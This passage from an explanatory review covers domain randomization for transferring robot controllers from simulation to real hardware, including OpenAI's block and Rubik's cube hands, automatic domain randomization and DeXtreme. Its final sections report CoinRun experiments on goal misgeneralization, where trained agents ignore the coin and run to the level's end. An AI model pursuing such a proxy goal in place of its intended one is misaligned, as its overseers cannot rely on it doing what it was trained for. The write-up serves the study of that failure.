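Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, applied the method to a much harder task. A five-fingered robot hand with 24 joints had to turn a block to one requested orientation after another without dropping it. The score was the number of successes in a row, up to 50. The team calibrated the simulator, then randomized sizes, masses, friction, damping, motor strength, joint limits and gravity around the calibrated values. They also added rough imitations of effects the simulator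 did not compute, such as slack in the tendons, delayed commands and motion-capture markers that briefly vanished. To account for anything else they had missed, they applied small random pushes to the block.

With all the randomizations included, the median score was 50 in simulation and 13 on the real hand. The real-hand median fell to 2 when the team left out either the physical parameters or the imitated effects, and to 0 without any randomization. Training with all the randomizations took about 100 years of simulated experience to reach a level that took 3 years in the plain simulator.

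Each median for the real hand comes from ten trials of a single trained network, and individual scores varied widely, from 1 to 50 with full randomization and from 1 to 45 without observation noise. The medians, 13 and 8.5, are too close to distinguish on this evidence. Leaving out the noise had a clearer effect when cameras replaced motion capture for locating the block, lowering the median from 11.5 to 3.5. The researchers had expected this because camera estimates are much noisier.

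Noise made almost no difference to the object detectors, had an uncertain effect on the hand with motion capture, and was one of the most important items to randomize for the puck. The detector experiments added noise to pixels, while the other two added it to measured positions and movements. Even so, a team could make a serious mistake by dropping noise from its list because an earlier study had found it unimportant.

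Two failures of the hand involved properties that the simulator left out or held constant. Sometimes an edge of the object caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand did not have. The team also tried a ball, which the hand could rotate only a few times in a row. They suggested that they might have needed to randomize parameters for rolling, which they had not done, or that rolling objects might be more sensitive to imperfections such as screw holes. Rolling matters little for a block, so the set of randomized parameters that was adequate for a block may have been inadequate for a ball.

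The team kept some variables away from the network altogether. The hand had touch sensors in its fingertips, but their readings also depended on air pressure, temperature and the shape of the contact, which would have been hard to simulate. The researchers therefore did not give the network these readings. The network could not rely on misleading readings as a result, but it also lost any useful information they carried.

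### When randomization is unnecessary or does not help

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, trained a four-legged robot called Laikago to trot and pace without randomizing its physics. The controllers worked on the real robot at the first attempt, which was surprising because an earlier project with the same model of robot had needed additional adaptation on the hardware. The controllers also kept the robot upright with an extra 8 to 10 kg on its back and with delays of up to 16 milliseconds.

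The team traced the difference to two design decisions. Their network received an estimate of the body's velocity, and their motors pulled the legs only gently towards the requested positions. The gentle pull let the legs give way when a foot hit the ground at an unexpected moment. Without the velocity estimate, the pacing robot often fell sideways. With stiff motors, the trotting robot sometimes kicked backwards before its foot reached the ground. Both versions failed on the real robot, even after the team randomized mass, inertia, motor stiffness and delay. Xie and colleagues concluded that domain randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings.

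The researchers also tested whether randomizing some variables helps a controller withstand others. They left sideways pushes and slopes out of training, then measured how much of each the simulated robot could withstand. For the pacing robot without velocity estimates, randomization raised the tolerable delay from 12 to 38 milliseconds. But the tolerable sideways push fell from 22 to 13 newtons, and the tolerable extra load fell from 18 to 9 kilograms, even though mass was among the randomized parameters. Results on slopes hardly changed. The real robot's delay was under 4 milliseconds, so it did not need the added tolerance for delay.

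These averages come from only three controllers per condition, and the packet of crisps shows that protection can sometimes extend to a new change. Still, the averages are evidence against the assumption that enough variation in the listed variables will make up for the ones left out. Randomization also made the robot more cautious, reducing its top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second in the original design, which had velocity estimates and gentle motors.

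Randomization did help when the team aimed it at a specific problem. A controller trained with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds, and no other randomized physics, tolerated delays of up to 32 milliseconds on the real robot, compared with about 17 without this training. Xie and colleagues therefore advise engineers to find out which parameters matter and randomize only those. But a test that varies one parameter at a time cannot find a parameter the tester has not thought of. According to the team, earlier researchers may have overlooked the choice of velocity estimate and motor setting.

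### What a success rate leaves open

The 38 successful grasps show only that the detectors were accurate enough on that table, with that camera and those objects. The result is equally consistent with detectors that rely on the target's shape alone and detectors that also rely on the table's height. Telling these apart would require changing the table's height and keeping everything else the same.

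Removing one kind of randomization does not identify the cue either. A lower success rate after Peng and colleagues fixed the time between actions could mean that the arm had learned to depend on perfectly regular timing. It could also mean that irregular timing had taught it slower, steadier movements that helped with other problems on the real arm.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also examined the network's memory. After the network had handled a simulated block for five seconds, they could predict from the memory's contents whether the block was larger or smaller than average, and were right in 80% of cases. This fits the idea that the network infers properties of its world and adapts to them. On the real hand, networks without memory reached a median of 3 or 3.5 consecutive successful rotations, against 13 with memory, although the trials took place at different times and repairs kept changing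 the hardware. The prediction result shows that the network stores information about size, but not how it uses that information or what else it stores that nobody tested for.

### How teams choose what to randomize now

Many teams still write long lists of variables to randomize by hand. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026), a study of a legged robot that explores mazes, randomizes the mass of the trunk, the size of the feet, the friction and damping of the joints, gravity, the softness of the ground, the strength of the motors and several kinds of delay and sensor error. The *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) gives ranges for a similar list for humanoid robots, such as 0.3 to 1.6 for static friction, and describes pushing the robot every one to three seconds. Some software comes with ready-made lists. *LocoManiLab* (2026), a testbed for humanoid robots, has three presets for visual variation.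 The lowest changes textures and lighting, the middle one adds the camera and the shading of materials, and the highest adds distractors, lens distortion and the robot's colour. Users can override the settings, but a preset used unchanged does not randomize any variable its designers left out.

Other teams first measure the robot and fit the simulation to it, a procedure called system identification, which narrows the ranges that randomization has to cover. In *AdaDexTrack* (2026), a project on dexterous robot hands, engineers moved each joint of the real arm and hand back and forth, recorded the response, and adjusted the simulated stiffness and damping until the simulated joint responded the same way. They then randomized the physics, with wider ranges for the objects that the hand would hold.

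Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared measuring the system with widening the training range, using a simulated pendulum. A second simulator with a hidden mass and length stood in for the real world. Scores were negative, and those closer to zero were better. A controller trained on the engineers' initial guess scored −771, and one trained on a wide range that included the true values scored −749, which is not a significant improvement. Ten measurement runs raised the score to −344. Once the team had any measurements, widening the range around the estimate made the results worse.

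This is good evidence for measuring what one can, but the experiment favoured measurement because both simulators used the same equations and only two numbers were unknown. Rizvi and Tomar point out that the main errors on real robots come from effects missing from the simulator, such as friction, slack and delay, and that their result does not apply to these errors. Measurement could also hide such an effect. If a real joint sticks and the simulated one cannot, fitting may produce a damping value that partly reproduces the sticking during the test movements but fails during others.

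For the same reason, *Physical AI* (2026) advises engineers to diagnose a mismatch before they change anything, because the simulator may have a wrong parameter value or lack a mechanism entirely. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists places to look, including temperature, wear, batteries and the numerical method that advances the simulation from one moment to the next. A battery's voltage drops when the robot works hard, which weakens the motors when they need the most power, and simulators rarely model this. Randomizing motor strength is only a partial substitute. If the program draws one value per episode, the simulated robot is sometimes weak for a whole episode, but it never weakens as a result of its own exertion.

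Teams also continue to test their lists of randomized variables by removing items. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) compares controllers trained without variation in the soil, the obstacles or the camera. Removing either the soil or the obstacle variation reduced success to below 70%, while removing the camera variation reduced it to about 80%. The tests took place in simulation, so this ranking applies only to simulated digging. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) describes the choice of parameters and ranges as typically problem-dependent and requiring manual tuning.

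The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends using plausible ranges, modeling realistic dependencies between parameters, and testing on settings kept out of training. It warns that implausible combinations can teach a controller to ignore differences that matter. Tests on held-out settings check whether a controller has merely fitted the training values, but the designers still decide which parameters to vary in those tests.

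Testing a controller in a second physics engine can vary conditions that its designers did not know to randomize. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained walking controllers for three humanoid robots in one simulator, Isaac Lab, and checked their responsiveness and robustness in another, MuJoCo, before comparing simulated and real performance on all three robots. A controller that depends on a quirk of the first engine may stumble in the second, even if no one has identified the quirk. This check misses any simplification that both engines share. For example, most robot simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid, so a controller that depends on rigidity could pass in both and still fail on a robot whose limbs bend.

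## Automatic domain randomization and the Rubik's cube hand

OpenAI's robotics team spent months tuning the randomization ranges for its 2018 block-turning hand, going back and forth between the simulator and the robot. For its next project, the team used automatic domain randomization (ADR), which sets the ranges during training. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* describes the algorithm and tests it on the block task and on a new task in which the same model of hand manipulates a Rubik's cube. An existing puzzle-solving program chooses which faces to turn. The neural network controls the fingers, which either turn the top face by 90 degrees or flip the whole cube to bring another face to the top.

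### How ADR sets a range

ADR begins with a single simulated world, whose parameters the team took from measurements of the real robot. Every parameter has a lower and an upper limit, and at the start the two are equal. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Pick one parameter at random and set it to either its lower or its upper limit.
2. Draw all the other parameters from their current ranges and run one episode.
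3. Store the number of successes (completed turns or flips, up to 50) in a list that belongs to that limit.
4. When the list holds 240 results, average them and empty the list. If the average is 20 or more, move the limit outwards by one small step. If it is 10 or less, move the limit inwards. Otherwise leave it where it is.

About half of all episodes are tests of this kind, and in the other half the program draws every parameter from its range. The policy trains on both kinds of episode.

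Take the size of the Rubik's cube. The simulator multiplies the standard size, about 57 millimetres, by e^(0.15λ), where λ is the number that ADR controls. One step changes λ by 0.02, which changes the size by 0.3%, or about 0.17 millimetres. The scores in this example are invented:

- At the start, the upper limit for λ is 0. The policy averages 26 successes there, so the limit moves to 0.02 and the largest cube is now 57.2 millimetres across.
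- Much later, the limit has reached 0.50, which corresponds to 61.4 millimetres. The policy averages 14 successes with cubes of this size. This is between the two thresholds, so the limit stays put.
- Meanwhile, ADR has widened the range for friction, so large cubes now sometimes come with slippery fingers. The next 240 episodes at the same limit average only 9 successes. The limit moves back to 0.48, or 61.3 millimetres.

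In the real training run, the range of sizes grew to between 49 and 66 millimetres, about fifty steps in each direction.

The team used a second network to locate the cube in camera images, and ADR set the randomization ranges for that network too. The network's score was the percentage of images on which every error stayed within its target, such as 5 millimetres for position and 5 degrees for orientation. ADR made the images more varied when the score rose above 70% and less varied when it fell below 30%.

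After the initial calibration, this loop uses no information from the real world. The range of cube sizes widens because the policy can handle larger cubes in simulation, whether or not real cubes vary that much. The loop counts the policy's successes without checking how it achieves them. If a fixed quirk of the simulator helps the policy score above 20, the limits move outwards and the quirk remains in all the new simulated worlds.

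### What people still decide

In its announcement of the project, also titled *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, OpenAI wrote that ADR "removes the need for domain knowledge". This fairly describes how ADR sets ranges, but the team still needed a great deal of domain knowledge to decide what to randomize.

The paper's appendix lists the parameters, including the mass and size of the cube, the damping and range of the joints, the stiffness of the tendons, the strength of the motors, friction, gravity and the length of a time step. As in 2018, the team wrote extra code to imitate delays and slack, and randomized its parameters. A separate list for the vision network covered cameras, lights, materials and image effects.

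The team randomized two settings for the Rubik's cube that it did not randomize for the block. Both control how the physics engine resolves contacts between objects. They are examples of what Jakobi called implementation aspects, because they exist only in the software. ADR could vary them only after the team had added them to the list of parameters to randomize.

People also chose the scale for each parameter. Increasing λ by 1 makes the cube 16% larger, but the same increase multiplies its sliding friction by 2.7. Every step changes λ by the same amount, so these scale factors determine how quickly each physical range can grow.

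### The entropy score

The team measured the amount of randomization with a quantity called ADR entropy:

H = (1/d) · Σ log(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ), summed over i = 1 to d.

Here d is the number of randomized parameters, φᵢᴸ and φᵢᴴ are the lower and upper limits of parameter i, and log is the natural logarithm. The score is measured in nats per dimension, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The score is 0 if every range has a width of 1, positive if the ranges are wider, and negative if they are narrower.

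Because the formula averages over the parameters on the list, a missing variable does not lower the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team randomizes three parameters, each over a range of width 2. The score is log 2, or 0.69. A colleague notices a fourth variable, which had been constant, and adds it with a range of width 0.1. The training worlds are now more varied, but the score drops to −0.06. If a listed parameter's range has zero width, the average is minus infinity. Removing that parameter from the list restores the score without changing the training worlds.

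A high entropy score means the listed ranges are wide in the units the designers chose. The score can help compare two stages of the same training run, but it does not measure how much of the simulator varies.

### Results with the block

The block task and its scoring were the same as in 2018. The team tested seven policies on the real hand, ten times each. The table gives the average number of successes, with the median for the real hand in brackets.

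| Policy | Training time | ADR entropy | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, tested again | not given | not given | 33.8 | 4.0 (2) |
| Manual ranges | 13.8 days | −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 (1) |
| ADR, small | 0.6 days | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 (0.5) |
| ADR, medium | 4.4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 (2) |
| ADR, large | 13.8 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 (11.5) |
| ADR, XL | longer, at larger scale | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 (12.5) |
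| ADR, XXL | longer, at larger scale | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 (42) |

The fairest comparison is between the policy with manual ranges and the large ADR policy. They had the same network design, training settings and training time, and differed only in the worlds they trained on. On the real hand, the ADR policy averaged 13.3 successes and the manual policy 2.7. In simulation, the manual policy did slightly better, partly because the test worlds came from the ranges it had trained on, so a team choosing by simulation scores alone would have picked the policy that did worse on the real hand.

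But the manual ranges date from 2018, and the team had since modified both the hand and the simulator without retuning the ranges. The old policy averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand in 2018, but only 4.0 when the team tested the identical network on the updated equipment. The matched comparison therefore shows that ADR beats outdated hand-set ranges, but not that it beats ranges freshly tuned for the same robot, since the large ADR policy's 13.3 is below the old policy's original 18.8. The XXL policy reached 32.0, but with ten trials each, its lead over 18.8 is only about one and a half times the standard error of the difference.

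The drop from 18.8 to 4.0 is also evidence about unlisted variables. The 2018 policy had trained with wide randomization and worked well, but some combination of hardware changes made it perform much worse. The researchers do not identify which changes were responsible.

Real-world performance rises steadily with entropy in the table. However, the small, medium and large policies are snapshots of a single training run, so the later ones had also trained for longer. The matched pair avoids this problem. So does a simulation-only experiment in which the team trained new policies from scratch with the ranges fixed at the small, medium, large or XL level. All of them improved more slowly than a policy whose ranges grew during training, and the policies with the widest fixed ranges were the slowest. ADR thus helps partly by presenting easy environments first.

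### Results with the Rubik's cube

To test the hand, the team placed a solved Rubik's cube in it and had it perform one particular scramble, which is as hard as solving a cube scrambled that way. The full sequence required 26 face turns and 17 flips, each counted as one success, for a total of 43. Sensors built into the cube measured the angles of its faces, and cameras tracked its position and orientation.

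In the matched comparison, again after two weeks of training, manual randomization averaged 1.8 successes and ADR averaged 3.8. Neither policy completed half of the sequence in any of its ten trials. The best manual trial had 4 successes and the best ADR trials had 8, but each policy had two trials with none. This is weak evidence for ADR, and much less striking than the result with the block.

The hand's well-known results came from a policy trained for several months on 64 graphics processors and about 29,000 processor cores. It averaged 26.8 successes, completing at least half of the sequence in six of ten trials and all of it in two. When the team replaced the sensor-equipped cube with an ordinary one that had a corner cut from each centre sticker, the cameras also had to supply the face angles. The average fell to 12.8, and the policy did not complete the sequence in any trial.

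Over those months, the policy accumulated roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. The team also improved the simulator, changed the network and revised ADR itself, and it did not train a policy with manual ranges for as long. The 26.8 is therefore a result of the whole system, and how much ADR contributed to it is unknown. Another long-trained policy had almost the same entropy, 0.467 against 0.479, but averaged 17.8. With ten trials each, this difference could be chance, but policies with similar entropy need not perform equally well.

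### Vision and calibration

The clearest evidence for randomization in this project comes from the vision network. Without randomization, the network estimated the cube's orientation with an average error of 3.95 degrees on simulated images and 128.83 degrees on real ones. Choosing orientations uniformly at random would give an average error of about 126 degrees, so the network was no better than guessing on real images. Its position error was 3 millimetres on simulated images and 69 millimetres on real ones. With manually chosen randomization, the orientation error was 6.52 degrees on simulated images and 7.81 degrees on real ones.

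Letting ADR set the ranges lowered the real orientation error only slightly further, to 7.48 degrees, and the position error from 6.5 to 6.2 millimetres. The orientation error on simulated images more than doubled, to 15.76 degrees, because ADR kept making those images harder. Real photographs had become easier for the network than its own training images, which fits the hope of Tobin and colleagues that reality would look like just another variation. For vision, then, randomizing the images at all mattered far more than whether an algorithm or a person set the ranges.

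Calibrating the simulator also helped a great deal. In the 2018 simulator, the two outer joints of each finger bent by roughly equal amounts, whereas in the real hand, as in a human one, the joint nearer the palm bends first. The team noticed the difference after sending identical commands to both hands and comparing the recorded movements. They added a tendon and pulleys to each simulated finger except the thumb, then adjusted the joint parameters until the simulated movements matched the real ones more closely.

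To measure the benefit, the team used a simplified cube with two movable faces. Over ten trials each, a policy trained in the old simulator averaged 4.8 face turns on the real hand, and one trained in the new simulator averaged 14.3. This gain is proportionally as large as many of the gains from randomization, and it came from finding an effect missing from the simulator. Widening the ranges of the old parameters would not have produced a finger whose joints bend in sequence. The team found the effect by comparing the simulation with the robot, a step that ADR does not include.

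### Policies that adapt instead of ignoring

The OpenAI team expected its policies to adapt to each simulated world. In the announcement, the team suggested that no single way of moving the fingers works in all the worlds ADR generates, and that the network is too small to memorize a solution for each. If so, the network has to use its memory to infer what kind of world it is in.

The team tested this idea as they had with the 2018 hand, by using the memory's contents to predict whether a parameter was above or below average. At the start of an episode, the predictions were close to chance. Within seconds, predictions of the cube's size were right more than 80% of the time, while predictions of the Rubik's cube's mass were right only 50 to 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that size matters more than mass for turning a face. The block policy's memory held more information about mass,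 possibly because that policy tossed the block around and needed to control its force.

They also divided the range of sizes into eight equal intervals and predicted which one the cube's size fell in. After five seconds with the cube, the uncertainty had fallen from 3 bits to about 2.1, equivalent to narrowing eight possible intervals to about four. It then levelled off, perhaps because a more precise estimate would not have helped control the fingers. Policies trained with more randomization stored more information about size. On the block task, the above-or-below prediction was 68% accurate for the small ADR policy and 83% accurate for the XL policy.

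A second experiment tested whether the policy uses what it stores. In 10,000 simulated trials, the team measured how long the hand took for each of 50 flips in a row. The average fell from about 5.6 seconds for the first flip to 4 seconds later on. After the tenth and thirtieth flips, the team then disturbed the system in one of three ways:

- They erased the network's memory and left the physics unchanged. The next flip took longer, and the time then fell again.
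- They redrew all the physical parameters and left the memory intact. The flips again became slower and then recovered, and the hand was more likely to fail than after losing its memory, perhaps because it kept making movements suited to the old physics.
- They disabled a random joint. Failures rose sharply and then became less frequent, but performance never fully recovered.

The first disturbance is the most informative because it changed nothing in the world, so the slower flips must have come from losing whatever the memory contained. The team calculated the times only from trials that reached all 50 flips. Otherwise, trials in the hardest worlds would have dropped out early, and the remaining times would have improved even without adaptation.

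Randomization therefore does not always produce invariance. The cube's size varied in every training run, and the policy learned to measure it. This is useful because a hand should grip a large cube differently from a small one. But a policy with memory can treat a spurious cue the same way. Suppose the arm in the opening example has memory and picks up several cubes in each episode, and that the lamp moves only between episodes. The arm could find the first cube by its shape, register which side the shadow falls on, and use shadows to find the other cubes in that episode. It could then still reach for black tape, even though the lamp's position was thoroughly randomized. Moving the lamp during an episode would make this strategy less useful.

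### A random network in place of unknown physics

The OpenAI team acknowledged that ADR cannot randomize effects missing from the simulator. To cover them, the team added a small neural network, which it called a random network adversary, to interfere with the robot. The team gave this network new random weights at the start of each episode and never trained it.

The adversary receives the positions of the fingertips and the position, orientation and face angles of the cube, and it outputs commands for the joints. The simulator mixes the two sets of commands:

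a = (1 − α) · a_robot + α · a_adversary.

When α is 0.1, a tenth of each command comes from the adversary. The adversary also pushes and twists every small piece of the Rubik's cube with strength β. ADR adjusts the ranges of α and β as it does for any other parameter.

This interference follows a pattern, unlike ordinary noise. In one episode, the adversary might always pull the thumb left when the cube tilts forward, and in the next it might do something quite different. A real but unmodelled effect, such as a cable that tugs on a finger in certain positions, would also follow a pattern. The team was surprised that untrained networks worked better than purely random disturbances or adversaries trained to make the robot fail. It attributes this to the greater variety of the untrained networks' interference.

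The adversary is a clever idea because it prepares a policy for many physical effects that nobody has named, and it improves on the random pushes in the 2018 project. The evidence for it is limited, because the team compared different adversaries by transfer from one set of simulated worlds to another. They did not test a policy trained without the adversary on the real hand, so its contribution there is unknown.

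The adversary's design also limits what it can imitate. It has no memory, so it cannot reproduce a motor that weakens after a minute of hard work. It acts on the robot's commands and on the cube, but not on camera images. Most importantly, it adds disturbances but leaves the constant features of the simulation in place. If the simulated cube always springs back in a certain way when squeezed, it still does so while the adversary pushes it, and a policy can still rely on that.

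### The glove, the tied fingers and the giraffe

The team also tested the real hand under disturbances that were absent from training. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* reports that the policy could still perform multiple turns and flips under all these conditions, but the team did not quantify the results. The announcement says that the hand managed most turns and flips, though not at peak performance. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* reports that the hand solved the cube under such conditions, which the paper does not claim.

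These demonstrations are encouraging, but without success rates nobody can tell how much each disturbance reduced performance. The team also did not report the same tests for a policy trained with manually set ranges, so the demonstrations cannot show that ADR was responsible.

Some of the disturbances resemble things that varied in training. The glove changes the friction and shape of the fingers, both of which the team had randomized. Poking the cube with a toy giraffe pushes it, and the adversary had often applied such pushes in training. As with the packet of crisps under the puck, a new object can have a familiar effect. Tied fingers are less like the training conditions, and so is the disabled joint in the simulated experiment. That experiment measured adaptation, and found that the policy adapted substantially but not completely to a fault that had not been among the randomizations.

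None of these tests can detect a spurious cue, because they make the task harder instead of changing a suspected cue and keeping the difficulty the same.

### ADR in DeXtreme

*DeXtreme* (Handa, Allshire and colleagues, 2022) applied ADR to the block task, using a cheaper four-fingered robot hand. The NVIDIA team ran 16,384 simulated hands at once on each of eight graphics processors and trained its best policies in two and a half days. It used 40% of the simulated hands to test the limits of the ranges, widening a range when the average exceeded 20 successes and narrowing it when the average fell below 5. The team started from ranges based on calibration or best guesses, whereas OpenAI had started from a single simulated world. It also chose a separate step size for each parameter, which made training more stable but required more manual tuning.

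On the real hand, the team ran ten trials on each of three days. The ADR policy averaged 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 successes, while the policy with manual ranges averaged 14.8, 11.9 and 10.0. These results strengthen the case for ADR because they come from another laboratory with a different hand and simulator, and because the manual ranges were not left over from older hardware. However, the ADR policy trained for longer, about 60 hours compared with 34. Individual trials also varied widely, from 1 to 112 successes for ADR, and the two medians were almost equal on the first day.

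The final ranges reflect what the policy could handle as ADR made the task harder. The range for the object's friction grew from 0.3–0.9 to 0.01–1.60 times the standard value. The upper limit on the motors' maximum effort rose from 1.1 to 2.49 times the standard value, but the lower limit stayed at 0.9. Weaker motors may have made the task too hard, or the team may have set a minimum. Either way, the policy trained a lot with motors stronger than standard and little with weaker ones, although wear is more likely to weaken a real motor.

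ADR did not control every listed parameter. The simulator could not change the mass or size of objects during a run, so the ranges for both stayed fixed. Gravity had to be the same for all the simulated hands, so it changed for all of them at once. Handa and colleagues also used a version of the random network adversary, which by the end of training could supply up to 16% of each command.

Handa and colleagues' best ADR policies reached an entropy of about −0.2. This is lower than the entropy of OpenAI's medium policy, which averaged only 3.2 successes, but the two values are not comparable because the hands, parameters and units all differ. Handa and colleagues call entropy a rough proxy because it does not account for how difficult each parameter makes the task.

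Handa and colleagues found that policies trained with identical randomization but different random seeds (the starting numbers for the computer's random choices) performed quite differently on the real hand. They suspect a "null space" of policies that are about equally good in simulation but not in reality, though they offer this as practical experience rather than a rigorous result. Such differences would be expected if simulation cannot distinguish a policy that follows the goal from one that exploits a feature the randomization did not vary, but small physical mismatches could also explain them. Either way, the finding weakens comparisons that test only one trained policy per method, as OpenAI's did.

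The ADR policies also tended to close the hand's fingers around the block. This hid the letters on its faces from all the cameras and made the estimates of its orientation unreliable. During training, the policy had received the block's simulated position and orientation with random errors added, and covering the letters did not make those errors worse. On the real robot, the errors depended on where the policy put the fingers. The team had randomized the size and frequency of the errors, but not their dependence on finger position. The policy still performed better overall than the one trained with manual ranges.

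The same work includes two accidental tests. In one, a loose wire affected the thumb in most of the trials on the real hand. The policies still scored well, although the team did not compare these results with results from an undamaged thumb. In the other, the team had covered the palm and fingers with tape for an unrelated project. Friction was one of the randomized parameters, but the tape added so much that the block no longer slid smoothly, and the team removed the tape from the palm.

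ADR tests one limit at a time and treats the parameters as independent. Handa and colleagues point out that the outcome can depend on the order in which the ranges grow, and that ADR may make a policy more tolerant of variation in one parameter while making it less tolerant of variation in another. They ran ADR separately on each processor, partly so that training would include several different combinations of extreme values.

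### Work since then

Researchers still use ADR in this form. *EigenDEXplore* (2026), a study of how robot hands can explore new movements efficiently, trains on the DeXtreme task with ADR and uses the entropy score to track progress. Its method averaged 12.3 consecutive successes at an entropy of −0.5, the best result among the methods compared. ADR mainly provides a curriculum here, making the training worlds harder as the policy improves.

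Other projects keep the curriculum but let people make some of the decisions. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts randomizing once the policy's success rate is high enough, then widens all the ranges together towards limits the researchers set in advance. This avoids early training failures, but someone must choose the final ranges, a task ADR was meant to automate.

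Other methods learn the distribution of worlds from real data. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) distinguishes these methods from curricula such as ADR. In one of them, a learned program adjusts the distribution of simulator parameters according to how well the robot performs on the target task. The offline method that Fickinger and colleagues analysed also belongs to this group and fits the distribution to recordings. ADR may spend much of its training on worlds that no robot will encounter, and real data can correct this. But these methods adjust probabilities over parameters that the simulator already has, so a missing parameter stays missing unless someone investigates why the simulation and the data disagree. *Dual Variational Autoencoders* itself draws its randomized parameters from fixed ranges, so automatic methods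 have not replaced the older practice.

Researchers have also applied randomization to language-model agents that use software tools. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trains such agents on examples with noisy text, temporary tool errors and irrelevant extra tools, which take the place of sensor noise, inaccurate physics and visual clutter. The researchers chose these three disturbances themselves, and an agent can still depend on anything else the examples have in common, such as a fixed order of tools.

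## Game experiments on which goal an agent learns

Changing a suspected cue without making the task harder is difficult with a robot hand but easy in a video game, where a small change to the program can move the goal.

### A randomized game with one constant

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for measuring how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles lie between them, and touching one ends the level. The agent earns a reward only for collecting the coin.

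A program generates each level from a random seed. It sets the difficulty, the number of sections, the length and height of each section, and how often obstacles appear. Backgrounds and floors also vary. There are about four billion seeds, and an agent in the largest training runs played about two million different levels.

Agents had to train on many levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Those trained on only 100 levels collected the coin in 99% of those levels but in only 67% of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the better of two network designs collected it in 98% of both training and new levels. Agents that played a new level in every episode did equally well, so they could not have been relying on the details of particular levels.

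However, the new levels also had the coin at the far right. An agent that looks for the coin would score 98% on them, and so would one that ignores the coin, avoids the obstacles and runs to the end. In the three-variable model from the theory section, the layout is Z, the coin's position is G and the end of the level is U.

In a second game, CoinRun-Platforms, Cobbe and colleagues scattered several coins at random across a larger level. They designed this game to be harder, requiring the agent to explore and remember where it has been. In both games they wanted to know how many training levels an agent needs, and for that question the fixed coin in CoinRun is a harmless simplification.

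### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place at the end of the level, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable position. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Agents trained from different random seeds behaved the same way.

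An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch a coin it could not see. Their agents touched the visible coin more often than this baseline, which suggests that the coin may have had some influence on them.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) followed the same training procedure in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right. They think the agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava, so it survived longer and passed more coins. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it.

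In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment at DeepMind. They tested their trained agents with the coin visible and with it invisible, and the average rewards were almost identical. Since only the coin's visibility changed, this is good evidence that these agents collected moved coins mostly by accident.

An agent that goes to the end of the level might be heading for the wall there, or it might be moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested which by letting the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

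The agent's network had an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come and guided the actor during training. In the levels with a passable wall, the critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, yet the actor carried on past it. A comparison of 950 images found no clear difference in the critic's estimates between images with a visible coin and images without one. The same constant feature of the game had therefore produced two different proxies in one network. A team that noticed its agent "going to the end" could still be wrong about what it would do in a level without a wall.

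### How little variation was enough

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin at a random position in some of the training levels. When they did this in 2% of the levels (about 2,000 of 100,000), the agents missed the coin far less often in the test. Larger shares reduced the failures further.

By Armstrong and colleagues' figures, an agent that always runs right misses about 41% of moved coins. If 2% of levels have a moved coin, ignoring it lowers the agent's average score by roughly 0.8 percentage points. That small incentive was enough to change what most agents learned to pursue.

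Shah and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, a network with memory, and a pool of nearly 100 million training levels. When the coin was always at the end of the training levels, their agents failed in the same way as Langosco and colleagues' agents. Their pool was a thousand times larger, but the extra levels did not help, as the three-variable model predicts.

Shah and colleagues then let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. The resulting agents collected the coin wherever it was in the test levels, including far to the left of any position used in training. The averages come from ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes.

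The program placed the coin 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along the level. If these positions were equally likely, the coin was short of the end in about two thirds of the training levels. Shah and colleagues' method of moving the coin often but not far worked, as did Langosco and colleagues' earlier method of moving it rarely but to any reachable position.

Realizing that the coin's position mattered was harder than randomizing it. The program can put the coin almost anywhere, and the reward moves with it because the agent earns the reward by touching the coin. Random placement also breaks the coin's link with background features that nobody has listed, as explained in the section on theory. In addition, an agent that runs right will pass near most coins anyway, so it has little new to learn.

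### Mazes, keys and monsters

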